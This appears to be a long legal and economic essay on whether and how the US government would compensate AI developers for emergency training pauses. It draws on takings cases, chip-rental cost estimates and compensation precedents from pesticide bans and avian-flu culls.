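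Justice Owen Roberts held that the jury had used the wrong price. The government should pay what a tenant would charge to empty a working warehouse for a short-term occupier, which would be more than the long-term rate. Moving costs count only as evidence of that price. The government owes separate payment for fixtures it destroys, but nothing for lost goodwill or harm to the business. Roberts worried that officials could otherwise take property for a month or a year at a time, keep renewing, and always pay the long-term rate.

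A paused developer should ask for the short-term price of computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip on one-year contracts in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. A court would probably trust the completed rentals more, because advertised prices show only what sellers hoped to get.

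### The laundry's lost customers

In Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court let an owner seek payment for lost customers as well. The Army took over a family company's laundry in Omaha and ran it for military personnel from November 1942 to March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it suspended its business. A jury had awarded it $252,000 in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear.

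The company argued that it should instead receive the difference between the plant's market value before and after the Army's stay. The justices refused because everyone had known from the start that the Army would return the plant, so a lease was the right comparison. But they voted five to four to let the company claim for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers. An owner who loses a building for good can usually take its customers to new premises, but the laundry's owners had few alternatives while they waited to get their plant back.

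Justice Felix Frankfurter required "solid evidence" that a buyer would have paid for the customers, and he limited payment to their value during the Army's stay. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that the government was paying for what the owner had lost, although the Army had no use for the laundry's customers.

If a federal laboratory took over the servers that a developer used for its subscribers, the developer could rely on *Kimball*. An order that only stopped a training run would be much harder to fit into the *Kimball* exception, as a gold-mining company found when officials ordered it to stop mining.

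### Orders that only forbid a use

Yuba Natural Resources owned the mining rights under a tract of federal land. In April 1976 the Army Corps of Engineers told it by letter that mining there was prohibited. Yuba was about to sign a joint venture with another company, and the deal collapsed. The Corps withdrew the letter in January 1982, after Yuba had won a lawsuit over its title. In the meantime, the price of gold had soared and then dropped.

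Yuba had asked for $34,144,400, according to the 1987 ruling in *Yuba Natural Resources Inc v. United States*. It received $580,555.40, less than 2 percent of that amount, plus interest. In the appeal over the amount, Friedman (1990) approved a calculation based on the unsigned joint venture agreement, which would have paid Yuba the equivalent of $25,000 a quarter (*Yuba Natural Resources, Inc. v. the United States*). He refused to add lost profits on the gold or the $477,240 Yuba had spent moving a dredge. He also rejected a claim for a percentage of gold sales, partly because Yuba had raised it too late and partly because nobody could know how much gold the venture would have produced.

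Friedman distinguished *Kimball*, where the Army had taken over a working business, because Yuba's venture had not started. The government would make the same argument about a model that had not finished training. In *Pettro v. United States*, Judge Horn also awarded rent rather than lost profits when the Forest Service stopped a man from removing gravel from his land.

In *Bass Enterprises v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims used a different measure and decided to award only the interest Bass would have earned on its delayed profits. The government had refused for almost four years to let the company drill eight oil and gas wells near a planned nuclear-waste site. The judge reasoned that the oil was still in the ground, so paying its full value would compensate the company twice. The finding of a taking was overturned after *Tahoe-Sierra*, so the company never received this compensation.

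The government might propose the same measure for AI, since a paused run can resume from its last checkpoint. If the finished model would have earned $2 billion in profit, a 30-day delay at 5 percent interest would cost only about $8 million. But unlike oil left in the ground, a model may lose most of its value if its rivals improve during the pause.

### Thirty days for 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computation in training, and each would rent for $2.50 an hour. A 30-day pause that left them all idle would cost the developer 100,000 × 720 hours × $2.50, or $180 million. If the developer could switch 80 percent of the chips to serving customers, or rent them out at the same price, the loss would fall to $36 million. A court would probably use the smaller figure because, according to Justia, compensation depends on what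 the owner lost.

The $2.50 price suits an H100, which is now an old chip. The table uses the rental prices for 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 and B300 are newer Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Price per hour | All 100,000 idle for 30 days | 80 percent switched to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.50 | $180 million | $36 million |
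| H100 | $2.95 | $212 million | $42 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $495 million | $99 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $685 million | $137 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $781 million | $156 million |

These prices are uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites a different tracker that put the B300 at $7.19 in the same week. At that price, the loss from the idle cluster would be $518 million instead of $781 million. Large customers also tend to pay less than small ones, and few people rent 100,000 chips for a single month. As in *Yuba*, the best evidence might be a contract the developer had negotiated itself.

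The 80 percent assumption matters more than the exact price. A developer can move its own chips to other work within days, but finding outside tenants takes longer and may require a discount. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep renting. The price was around $5 an hour, compared with an average of $6.53 in recent deals. If the developer in the original example had to rent out its 80,000 chips at a 25 percent discount, its loss would double to $72 million.

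### Restarting, staff, power and cloud contracts

The next table adds costs other than chips to the original example, assuming that the developer switches 80 percent of the chips at full price. The numbers for staff and power are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost | Would a court pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour | $36 million | Yes, as rent |
| Restarting | One day of work by the whole cluster | $6 million | Probably not as a separate item |
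| Idle staff | 300 people costing $1 million a year each | $25 million | Probably not |
| Power saved | 1.4 kilowatts per idle chip at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | −$2 million | It could reduce the award |

The developer would lose about $65 million and might recover a little over half of it. Under *General Motors*, the cost of restarting counts only if it would raise the rent an owner would demand. Courts normally treat wages for idle staff as harm to the business, which the Takings Clause does not cover. Savings on electricity reduce the award because cloud rents usually include power, and an idle chip uses very little. A developer that had promised to buy a fixed amount of power would save less.

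Cloud contracts need separate treatment because a developer that rents its chips doesn't own the hardware. In United States v. Petty Motor Co. (1946), the Supreme Court held that a tenant whose lease the government takes should receive the value of using the property minus the rent it had agreed to pay. A developer paying a contract price of $2.35 an hour for H100s when the market price was $2.95 would get 60 cents per chip-hour, or $43 million for the whole cluster over 30 days. But this formula makes sense only if the developer stops paying rent. If it still had to pay the cloud provider, its loss would be close to the full market price.

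Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX computing power through 2029, with payments reaching $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. At that rate, if an order made a tenth of the capacity unusable for a month, Anthropic would still owe about $310 million for it, unless its contract excused the payment.

### Chips that lose value with age

Chips also lose value during a pause. Freedom Bunker puts the US price of a server with eight B300s at $770,000 to $1.2 million. If the owner spreads that cost evenly over six years, 100,000 chips lose between $134 million and $208 million in value a month. The developer could not add this loss to the rent, because the rent already covers it. The rent in *Kimball* included normal depreciation, and the laundry received extra money only for unusual damage.

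Chips have also been holding their value better than accountants assume. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes an Andreessen Horowitz analysis that found chip rents 9 to 143 percent above what steady depreciation over six years would imply. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive said that some customers renewing leases on older chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and Nvidia sells the chips, so both benefit if people believe chips hold their value, but the rental prices support the claim.

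High rents increase the award if the developer wins, but they make a taking harder to prove because the pause removes a smaller share of a chip's lifetime income. If a chip earns a steady income for six years, a nine-month pause removes about 13 percent of that income. The loss was 37 percent in the earlier *Penn Central* example, where chips lost a third of their earning power each year. The startup with a nearly even chance in that example would have a weaker case if 2026 prices lasted.

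### Interest on a late payment

The government usually pays years after a temporary taking, so the Constitution requires it to add interest. In *Kimball*, interest ran on each year's rent from the date the rent was due. If a court awarded $180 million and the government paid five years later, interest at 4 percent a year would raise the total to about $219 million. That might be fair to a large company with plenty of cash, but a startup that had borrowed $180 million at 12 percent would owe about $317 million by then.

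### The lost lead over rivals

Rent measures what the chips could have earned from an ordinary tenant, but the developer was using them to build a model that might have been the best on the market for a few months. Suppose the new model would earn an extra $500 million a month until a rival caught up six months later. If officials pause only this developer for a month, the rival still catches up on the same date, and the developer loses one of those six months, or $500 million. That is almost three times the rent on the idle cluster in the original example, and a court would probably reject the claim as speculative.

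If officials pause every developer for a month, the rival is also a month late, so the developer still gets its six good months, but a month later. Its loss is then mainly one month's interest on $3 billion, or about $12.5 million at 5 percent. A pause that binds everyone can therefore cost each developer much less than a pause that binds only that developer. The saving would be smaller if foreign companies kept training, or if rivals below the compute threshold could catch up.

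A general pause would, however, make idle chips harder to rent out, because every developer would be looking for tenants at once, and prices would fall. Elon Musk has warned that extreme government restrictions could weaken demand for computing power, according to Sen. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in November 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. Freedom Bunker reports that unusually many used B300 systems then came up for sale, and that US rents for the chip fell. Developers would want a court to use the rents from before the pause order. They could argue that since the government does not have to pay for increases in value that it causes, it should not benefit from a fall that it causes either.

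### Pauses that developers chose for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in August and September 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its September post *Path to Astra* says it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described pausing its riskier training exercises for several weeks and halting outside cybersecurity tests. OpenAI stopped much more in late September. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

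Neither company appears to have published what these pauses cost. At B200 rental prices, leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $32 million. The actual cost in August was probably lower, because both companies stopped only part of their work and could use the chips for something else. OpenAI also still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, despite the August pause.

The government could use this evidence against a developer that claimed a two-week order had ruined it. But a company that pauses voluntarily chooses when to pause, what to stop and when to restart, so its pause is likely to cost less than an order of the same length. The open-ended pause in September is a closer comparison, and a record of what it cost OpenAI would be more useful to a court than any of the estimates above.

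### What the Fable 5 order could have cost

A quick but crude way to price the Fable 5 order is to take Anthropic's total revenue for the nineteen days the model was offline. If annual revenue were a round $50 billion, that would be $2.6 billion.

This is an upper limit on the sales lost during those days, because many customers could keep using Anthropic's other models and subscribers may have kept paying. Fable 5 had been public for just three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. If the withdrawn models would have brought in a fifth of revenue, and two-thirds of that money went to the company's older models instead, the lost sales would be about $170 million. The company would also have saved the cost of running the models for those customers.

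Some harm could have continued after the models came back, if customers had moved to a rival and stayed there. A court would be unlikely to compensate Anthropic for that harm unless *Kimball* applied, and the government never ran Anthropic's business as it ran the company's in that case. The court would more likely award the rent on the servers that had run the two models, minus whatever Anthropic earned by using those servers for its other models.

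## How would payment change what officials and developers do?

Payment would make officials more careful about ordering pauses only if the money came from a budget they cared about. If the Treasury paid and the agency lost nothing, developers would resist less and officials would probably order more pauses. Developers would have less reason to prevent the dangers that lead to pauses, but also less reason to hide them. Economists and lawyers have argued about these effects since the 1960s, mostly in disputes over land.

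### The cost of leaving losses unpaid

The law professor Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, compared three amounts. Efficiency gains are the benefits of a government measure minus the losses it causes. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources it takes to agree on compensation. Demoralization costs are the harm caused when the government does not pay, including the resentment of the losers and their sympathizers and the production lost when people who fear similar treatment work or invest less.

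Michelman concluded that the government should pay when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and should drop the measure if the lower of the two exceeds the efficiency gains. Suppose a pause has net benefits of $100 million, leaving the developer unpaid would discourage $30 million worth of future production, and settling its claim would cost $5 million. The government should then order the pause and pay. If the net benefits were only $3 million, it should not order the pause, because the $5 million settlement cost would exceed them.

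This rule supports paying for idle chips more than paying for a lost lead over rivals. A court can look up chip rental prices, but it might need years of expert testimony to estimate what a delayed model would have earned. Settlement costs also include handling similar claims that officials could not easily distinguish from the first. If paying a developer meant hearing claims from every customer that lost access, as Legion did in June, the process could cost more than it was worth.

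Michelman also had to explain why an uncompensated loss caused by the government should discourage people more than an earthquake would. He suggested that people can adjust to random misfortune but stay on edge if they think a majority might exploit them. He presented this as an assumption behind the law, not a proven fact. The explanation fits an order against one company better than a rule for the whole industry. He also asked whether the people who bear a burden had enough influence to win something in return. Large AI companies often have that influence, as Anthropic showed by negotiating Fable 5's return in nineteen days. A startup would have a stronger claim to compensation on this ground.

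### Payment as a price

Payment might also improve officials' decisions. Fiscal illusion is the idea that officials ignore costs that do not appear in their budgets. An agency that pays nothing for a pause may treat it as free even if it wastes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing time. Having to pay would make the agency decide whether the pause is worth the money.

Michelman thought payment mattered most when the benefits of a measure were doubtful, because it helps show that the government is not simply moving wealth from one group to another. *The Price of Public Action* (Stephenson 2008) similarly argues that, in constitutional law, a government that adopts a policy despite substantial extra costs is more likely to have an important reason for it. A judge who could not assess the secret evidence behind a pause might therefore treat an agency's willingness to spend its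 own money as some evidence that the pause was important. The agency's decision would be much weaker evidence if the Treasury paid.

### Proposals to pay people detained in emergencies

The US government detained about 1,200 people in the two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and held many of them for months without charge. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Eugene Kontorovich proposed paying innocent people caught up in such sweeps. A company that loses money suffers far less than a person who loses their freedom. But officials who order an emergency pause in AI training would also be acting quickly on weak evidence, and might stop a company that has done nothing wrong.

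Ackerman wanted the agency in charge of the detentions to pay compensation from its own budget. He expected this to make it put more effort into finding out which detainees were innocent, instead of just arresting more people. In a later version, reviewed in the magazine America, he recommended automatic payments of $500 a day. An agency that paid for each day of a pause in AI training would likewise have a reason to send engineers to investigate quickly. Ackerman accepted that agencies might expect Congress to refund some of the money, but thought few would count on getting all of it back.

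Ackerman would pay every detainee at first and recover the money from those whom a court later convicted, because families need help immediately. A startup that has borrowed to buy chips would also need help immediately. Ackerman also noticed that if officials owed nothing to people they charged with crimes, they would have a reason to charge the innocent. A pause scheme that denied payment to careless developers could also tempt officials to accuse careful developers of carelessness.

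Kontorovich (2003), in *Liability Rules for Constitutional Rights*, was more concerned with judges. A judge who finds a detention unconstitutional normally orders the person's release. In an emergency, the judge may rule the detention lawful for fear of releasing an attacker, which leaves innocent detainees with neither freedom nor money. Kontorovich points out that the courts did not strike down the mass detentions of the Civil War, the Second World War or the months after September 11. He would instead let judges keep detainees in custody for a limited time and award them damages.

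A judge would probably be reluctant to restart a training run that officials had called a catastrophic risk. If the judge could award money instead, the developer could win its case while the run stayed paused. The Takings Clause already allows compensation for some losses, but usually not when officials exceeded their authority. Kontorovich's approach would also cover unconstitutional orders, though he notes that Congress would have to let people sue the government over them.

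He answers the worry that the government might go on a "shopping spree" for rights by limiting the use of damages to real emergencies. Courts would still block orders that officials issued in bad faith. He also suggests that the arrangement could end after a period such as six months, when the government would have to release the detainees. He is confident partly because the government does not control whether an emergency occurs. That is less reassuring for AI, because officials would be judging what a model might do, often from evidence that outsiders cannot see. Ackerman would have required an actual attack first, since security services can always report a threat. But a training pause is meant to prevent a disaster, so officials cannot wait for one.

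### Do officials notice the money?

The fiscal-illusion argument, that having to pay would restrain officials, assumes that they treat public money roughly as a company treats its own. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argues that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. An official does not keep what the agency saves, and voters may never connect their taxes with a particular pause. Payment might still change the politics, because a company that expects compensation has less reason to complain. In that case payment would make pauses easier to order, the opposite of what the fiscal-illusion argument predicts.

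A court judgment usually does not shrink the agency's budget, because the Treasury pays most judgments against the United States from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation. This weakens the argument by supporters of government liability that judgments have political consequences because they take money from programs that voters want. Payment can also take so many years that the official who ordered the pause has left by then.

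Kontorovich admits it is unclear how much court-ordered compensation changes official behavior. He suggests a national tax that would apply only when a court found that detainees were due damages, so that voters would connect the tax to the damages. He also notes that the Justice Department officials responsible for the September 11 detentions repeatedly worried about being sued personally. This supports the view that officials respond to financial costs, but mainly to those that fall on them or their agency.

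### A simple model of who pays

Suppose a pause costs a developer $200 million. Without compensation, the developer fights the order in public and in Congress, which the official finds as unwelcome as losing $50 million of the agency's money. With compensation, the developer fights less, and the official finds this as unwelcome as losing $10 million. The official orders a pause when its expected benefit to the public exceeds the costs he or she notices.

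Apart from legal fees and the cost of raising taxes, compensation only moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so it does not raise the pause's cost to society. A pause is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds $200 million. Without payment, the official acts whenever the benefit exceeds $50 million, so a pause with a benefit of $100 million would go ahead even though it costs the developer $200 million. If the agency pays, the official acts only above $210 million, which is close to the right threshold. If the Treasury pays and the official ignores the expense, the threshold falls to $10 million, so Treasury payment leads to more unjustified pauses than no payment.

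These results assume that the official counts the full public benefit. Every threshold is four times as high if the official counts only a quarter of it, and half as high if the official counts it double, perhaps from fear of being blamed for a disaster.

| Who pays the developer | Official counts the full benefit | Official counts a quarter | Official counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 million | $200 million | $25 million |
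| The agency | $210 million | $840 million | $105 million |
| The Treasury | $10 million | $40 million | $5 million |

Suppose a pause would remove a 1 percent chance of a $30 billion disaster. The expected benefit is $300 million, so the pause is worthwhile. An official who counts only a quarter of that benefit sees $75 million, and would order the pause if the developer went unpaid but not if the agency had to compensate it. In the same column, leaving the developer unpaid gives exactly the right threshold, $200 million. The exact match is a coincidence, but neglecting the developer's loss can offset neglecting part of the public's benefit.

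Serkin (2006) argued that local governments avoid risk, so the prospect of a large takings judgment may stop them from making useful regulations. Because they also ignore benefits to neighboring towns, he proposed reducing the compensation they owe and letting them collect money from neighbors who benefit. A federal agency with a fixed budget might hesitate to order a pause for similar reasons, especially since a pause would also protect people in other countries, who do not vote in American elections.

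It is hard to say whether most officials would undervalue or overvalue pauses. Nobody can see a disaster that a pause prevented, while the developer's idle chips and unhappy customers are obvious, which leads to too few pauses. But after a serious AI incident, officials would be more afraid of allowing a second one, and the same agency might order too many.

Splitting the bill between the agency and the Treasury could help in either case. If the official counts a fraction *v* of the public benefit and the agency pays a share *s* of the $200 million, the threshold is (10 + 200*s*) / *v* million dollars. The agency's share should be *v* − 0.05 to bring the threshold to $200 million. An official who counts the full benefit should face 95 percent of the bill, and one who counts a quarter should face 20 percent. Congress could not use the formula to set the correct share because it could not measure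 *v*, but the formula does show that making the agency pay everything works well only if its officials count nearly all of the public benefit.

### Moral hazard

Compensation also affects developers, because people tend to take less care when someone else bears their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) describes how compensation can lead landowners to overinvest. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of taking a piece of land whatever the owner does with it. A building on the land would cost $100 million and be worth $105 million, but it would be useless if the government took the land. On average it would be worth $94.5 million, which is less than it would cost, so nobody should build it. An owner who expected full compensation would build it anyway, because they would have either the $105 million building or $105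 million in compensation for it.

The economists concluded that paying nothing can be efficient when the government's decision does not depend on how the owner uses the land. When the decision does depend on land use, neither full payment nor zero payment is generally efficient. Training pauses are closer to the second case, because officials would consider what a developer was doing. A developer that expected no payment might split a run into pieces to stay below a threshold. A developer that expected the agency to pay might deliberately make a pause more expensive. If it bought enough extra chips to double the cost of a pause to $400 million, the official in the model would need a benefit of $410 million to act.

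This research weakened part of Michelman's argument. According to the online guide *Legal Theory*, critics in the 1980s said he should not have counted reduced investment as a cost of refusing to pay. If the government may need to take an asset, some investment in that asset is wasteful, and full payment encourages that waste. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should consider the risk of a pause before building a cluster that is useful only for the most dangerous training runs.

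In 1986, the law professor Louis Kaplow extended the argument to losses from changes in the law generally. He compared government compensation to insurance and argued that private markets usually handle such risks better. As *Uncompensated Takings* explains, scholars who take this view think private insurance against takings would reduce moral hazard and administrative costs. An insurer could, for example, charge a careless AI developer more. But hardly anyone sells such insurance. Kontorovich attributes this partly to moral hazard and partly to adverse selection, in which the owners most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

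Investors can also protect themselves by holding shares in many companies, so that a pause at one does them little damage. This works well for shareholders of a large company like Google, but less well for a startup's founders, who may have most of their wealth in one company. The argument against paying is therefore stronger for large developers than for small ones.

Miceli's *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (2007) disputes the result that compensation leads landowners to overinvest. In his model, landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule, and they authorize the government to acquire the right amount of land. AI developers, by contrast, do not decide which runs officials may stop, and other taxpayers would provide most of the money. A developer could therefore gain from a generous payment rule in a way that landowners who pay for one another's compensation could not.

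### Precautions, and a rule for conditional payment

Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance of an uncompensated pause that would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss is $20 million, so precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. Precautions that cut the risk to 4 percent would be worth up to $12 million. If the government promised to cover the whole loss, the developer would no longer have this reason to spend anything on precautions.

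A developer that expected compensation would still have other reasons to take care. A dangerous model could injure people, bring lawsuits or drive customers away. Courts would also be unlikely to award the full $200 million loss. If the developer received only $40 million in rent, it would still expect to lose $16 million from a 10 percent risk of a pause, so most of its reason for taking care would remain. Payment would weaken that reason only if precautions made officials less likely to order a pause. If officials would pause every large run however safely the developer had worked, refusing to pay would not make anyone more careful.

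Thomas Miceli and the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way around the problem in 1994. The government would pay full compensation if its restriction was inefficient, meaning that it cost the owner more than it benefited the public, and nothing if it was efficient. Suppose that a pause would cost a developer $200 million, that the agency pays under this rule, and that the official counts the full public benefit. If the benefit were $100 million, the agency would owe $200 million, so the official would drop the idea. If the benefit were $300 million, the pause would go ahead without compensation. Developers would still have a reason to take precautions, since they could expect no money for justified pauses.

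The rule is better than always paying or never paying, but it depends on judges' ability to estimate the benefit of a pause, which is difficult when the evidence is secret and the danger never materialized. If judges wrongly ruled against one in five justified pauses, an official ordering a justified pause would face an 80 percent chance of a $50 million fight and a 20 percent chance of a $210 million loss, or $82 million on average. An official who counted only a quarter of a $300 million benefit, or $75 million, would not act. Judges could make fewer mistakes by asking what officials could reasonably have known when they issued the order.

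### Suppressing a rival

Officials might pause one developer to help another. Compensation would do little to prevent this, because it covers much less than the victim loses. In the earlier example, a one-month pause cost a leading developer $500 million in lost sales, while the rent on its idle chips was at most $180 million. The rival could gain hundreds of millions of dollars without having to pay the compensation, and the official would not have to pay it either if the Treasury did.

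Payment could even make this abuse easier, because a developer expecting compensation might be less likely to fight the pause. A court order ending the pause would be a better remedy, and Kontorovich would allow one if officials had acted in bad faith. Since bad faith is hard to prove, officials could also be required to explain why they had not stopped rivals doing similar work. An honest agency could usually do so quickly.

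### Paying a favored firm to stop

Compensation also creates a new opportunity for abuse. Suppose a politically connected developer has 100,000 chips and is about to abandon a disappointing training run. Officials order it to stop for 30 days, accept its claim that the whole cluster is idle, and pay it $180 million, the full rent in the earlier example. If the developer moves 80 percent of the chips to other work, it loses $36 million or less and makes a profit of at least $144 million.

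Courts would be unlikely to stop a pause that a developer wanted for the compensation, since the developer would not want to sue and its competitors might have no right to. Making the agency pay from its own budget would help, because its staff would not want to lose money for their programs. But a president could overrule them or ask Congress to replace the money. A safer approach would be to pay somewhat less than the proven loss, so that no firm would want to be paused, and to publish each payment.

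### Renewing orders indefinitely

Officials could also turn a short emergency order into a long one by renewing it repeatedly. If each 30-day order cost the agency $200 million, six months would cost it $1.2 billion, and it would have to justify every extension in its budget. If the Treasury paid instead, the cost would not restrain the agency. The developer might also prefer regular payments to fighting the order for months, so a paid pause could last longer than an unpaid one.

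Votes in Congress could prevent this more directly. In The American Prospect, Ackerman proposed letting a president declare an emergency alone for only a week or two, after which a majority of both houses could extend it for two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent every time after that. The 80 percent requirement would begin a little more than six months into the emergency. The later version reviewed in the magazine America would allow 60 to 90 days at first, then 30-day extensions with the same rising majorities.

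*The Priority of Morality*, a critical response to Ackerman, concedes that his plan might end emergencies on time but objects that a time limit does not settle what officials may do while the emergency lasts. Applying the plan to AI raises another problem, because a dangerous model does not become safe after six months, and under the 80 percent rule a company would need only 21 senators on its side to end the pause. That might be acceptable if officials could issue a new order based on new evidence, but then they could avoid the limit by finding new evidence every few months.

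### Would developers report dangers sooner?

A developer often knows about a problem before anyone else does. Suppose it notices that a model in training is behaving dangerously. If it keeps quiet, officials have a 10 percent chance of finding out and ordering a pause that costs it $200 million. If it reports the problem, the chance of a pause is 60 percent. Without compensation, its expected cost is $20 million if it keeps quiet and $120 million if it reports, so a developer that considered only the money would keep quiet.

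Full compensation for everyone would remove the penalty for reporting, but it would not give the developer a reason to report. Paying only developers that reported would be better. In this example, silence would still cost $20 million on average, and reporting would cost less than that if the government covered more than five-sixths of the loss. With 90 percent coverage, reporting would cost $12 million on average, so the developer would still have a reason to avoid the danger in the first place.

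These percentages are invented, and real developers consider more than the cost of a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in August without a promise of compensation, but they set the terms themselves. A company might be much less willing to report a problem if officials could then stop its work for as long as they liked. A promise to pay would reassure the company only if the money was reliable and arrived quickly, which a claim in the Court of Federal Claims cannot ensure.

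### Would voters accept paying rich firms?

A $200 million payment would cost about $1.50 per American household, but voters might object more to who receives the money than to the amount. Ackerman observed that Americans supported generous payments to the families of people killed on September 11 but did not demand any for the innocent people detained afterward. AI companies are likely to get even less sympathy than the detainees did, particularly if their own model caused the alarm.

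The unpopularity of paying a wealthy company could discourage pauses even if the Treasury paid. Suppose an official counted the bad headlines as a $60 million loss, on top of $10 million for the fight. The official would then act only if the benefit exceeded $70 million, compared with $50 million if nobody paid. This result fits Levinson's view that political consequences matter more than money. But it would discipline officials poorly, because they would hesitate most to pause unpopular companies, whether or not those companies' models were dangerous.

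Michelman thought legislatures and agencies had left too much of the compensation problem to the courts. Congress would probably find it easier to promise payment before an emergency, when the promise would cover any developer and not look like a gift to a particular one. Voters might also accept paying a startup's rent and wages more readily than replacing a large company's lost profits. Limiting payment this way would direct the money to the firms least able to survive a pause, but it would give the largest developers, whose runs officials are most likely to stop, little financial reason to support the scheme.

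## What happened when governments paid for emergency restrictions?

When someone else pays for an emergency order, officials may keep renewing it. Since May 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE) has issued seven orders to keep a Michigan coal plant open, and the plant's owner expects to seek more than $300 million from electricity customers. Evidence from three other cases is more mixed. The US government has paid owners of dangerous pesticides and infected poultry flocks, and Germany paid the owners of nuclear reactors that it closed after the Fukushima accident. Of the four cases, only the German one began with an order much like a training pause.

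### Pesticides that EPA withdrew

A company cannot normally sell a pesticide in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. If EPA later decides that a product is too dangerous, it can cancel the registration. Cancellation can take years, so EPA can suspend a product in the meantime, and in an emergency it can do so immediately. Like an order to pause AI training, an emergency suspension stops an activity before officials finish debating the danger.

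In 1972 Congress added a payment clause to the federal pesticide law. According to EPA's published history, the agency had to reimburse holders of suspended and cancelled products, such as dealers with unsold stock, for their financial losses, up to the cost of the pesticide. It also had to accept some of these products and dispose of them at government expense.

This bill may have discouraged EPA from acting. It grew with the amount of a product in barns and warehouses, so suspending the most popular pesticides would have cost the agency the most, and those pesticides may also have exposed the most people. This would be the opposite of fiscal illusion, in which governments act too readily because they don't pay the costs.

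But EPA had other reasons to be slow. ACUS (1993), a federal body that studies how agencies work, reported that formal hearings over cancellations had averaged more than 1,000 days. The review EPA designed to be quicker, for the most worrying pesticides, also came to take years, sometimes more than a decade. These delays would have held up cancellations even if EPA had owed no compensation. They explain less about emergency suspensions, which can take effect before any hearing. The claim that having to pay compensation discouraged EPA from acting is plausible but unproven. A fair test would compare how quickly EPA acted against products with large and small stocks, allowing for how dangerous each one was.

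Congress rewrote the payment clause in *Public Law 100-532* (1988). According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the current statute, the government now pays most holders only if Congress has approved the money in advance. The main exception is end users, such as farmers who bought a pesticide to spray it, who are still entitled to payment from the Judgment Fund rather than EPA's own budget. Sellers must refund dealers and other buyers who are not end users, unless the seller told them in writing at the time of sale that it would not give refunds.

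Comparing the years before and after 1988 doesn't isolate the effect of compensation, because Congress changed several things at once. Ferguson and Gray (1989) explain in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* that the law also greatly accelerated EPA's review of old pesticides. If EPA acted faster in the 1990s, the cause could be the new review timetable rather than lower compensation costs.

The current statute does not cover a temporary suspension, the situation closest to a pause. Under the text in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), the government pays only if EPA suspends a product and then cancels it. If EPA suspended a weedkiller for six months and then cleared it, a farmer would get nothing under this clause, even if the planting season had passed.

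EPA issued an emergency order against DCPA, a weedkiller that posed risks to unborn babies whose mothers had been exposed to it. The order took effect on 6 August 2024, and EPA permanently cancelled the product on 23 October. In between, the manufacturer, AMVAC, began refunding distributors, retailers and farmers for unopened stock. EPA's instructions for remaining claims allow only end users to apply. They can recover the product's market value just before the order, minus any refund, but nothing for transport or for crops lost because they could not use it. Anyone who accepts the money must give up all future claims against the government over the order.

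Suppose a grower had $10,000 worth of DCPA, got $7,000 back from AMVAC and lost $20,000 worth of crops to weeds. EPA would approve at most $3,000, the value of the DCPA that AMVAC hadn't refunded. The government's bill was also small partly because AMVAC paid first, perhaps to keep its customers or avoid lawsuits, and another manufacturer might not do the same. The small bill may have made it easier for EPA to act, but the danger to unborn babies would have been a strong reason to act at almost any price.

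### Flocks destroyed for avian influenza

Highly pathogenic avian influenza kills chickens and turkeys quickly and spreads easily between farms, so officials destroy the whole flock when they find it. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, compensates the owners, partly so that farmers will report sick birds promptly. A farmer who expected no compensation might wait a few days to report while the virus spread to neighboring farms. A developer that fears a pause has a similar reason not to report problems.

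The current outbreak began in 2022, and by the end of 2024 APHIS had paid nearly $1.1 billion to more than 1,200 producers. The virus had struck 67 commercial farms at least twice, 18 of them three times or more. These 67 farms were fewer than 6 percent of the recipients but had received over $365 million, about a third of the money. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives a lower figure of about $227 million for farms with several infections. The two figures may cover different dates or payments. The larger one seems to include payments for first infections, so it overstates the cost of the repeats.

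These numbers could be a sign of moral hazard, but there are other explanations. Wild birds carry the virus, so a careful farm beside a lake may catch it more often than a careless one far from water. Large farms receive larger payments, but they also get more visits from people and trucks. APHIS thinks most poultry farmers take strong precautions and can prevent reinfection. Farmers also lose income while their barns are empty, whatever APHIS pays for the birds. It is hard to tell how much the payments contributed, because there is no similar group of American farms that expected no payment.

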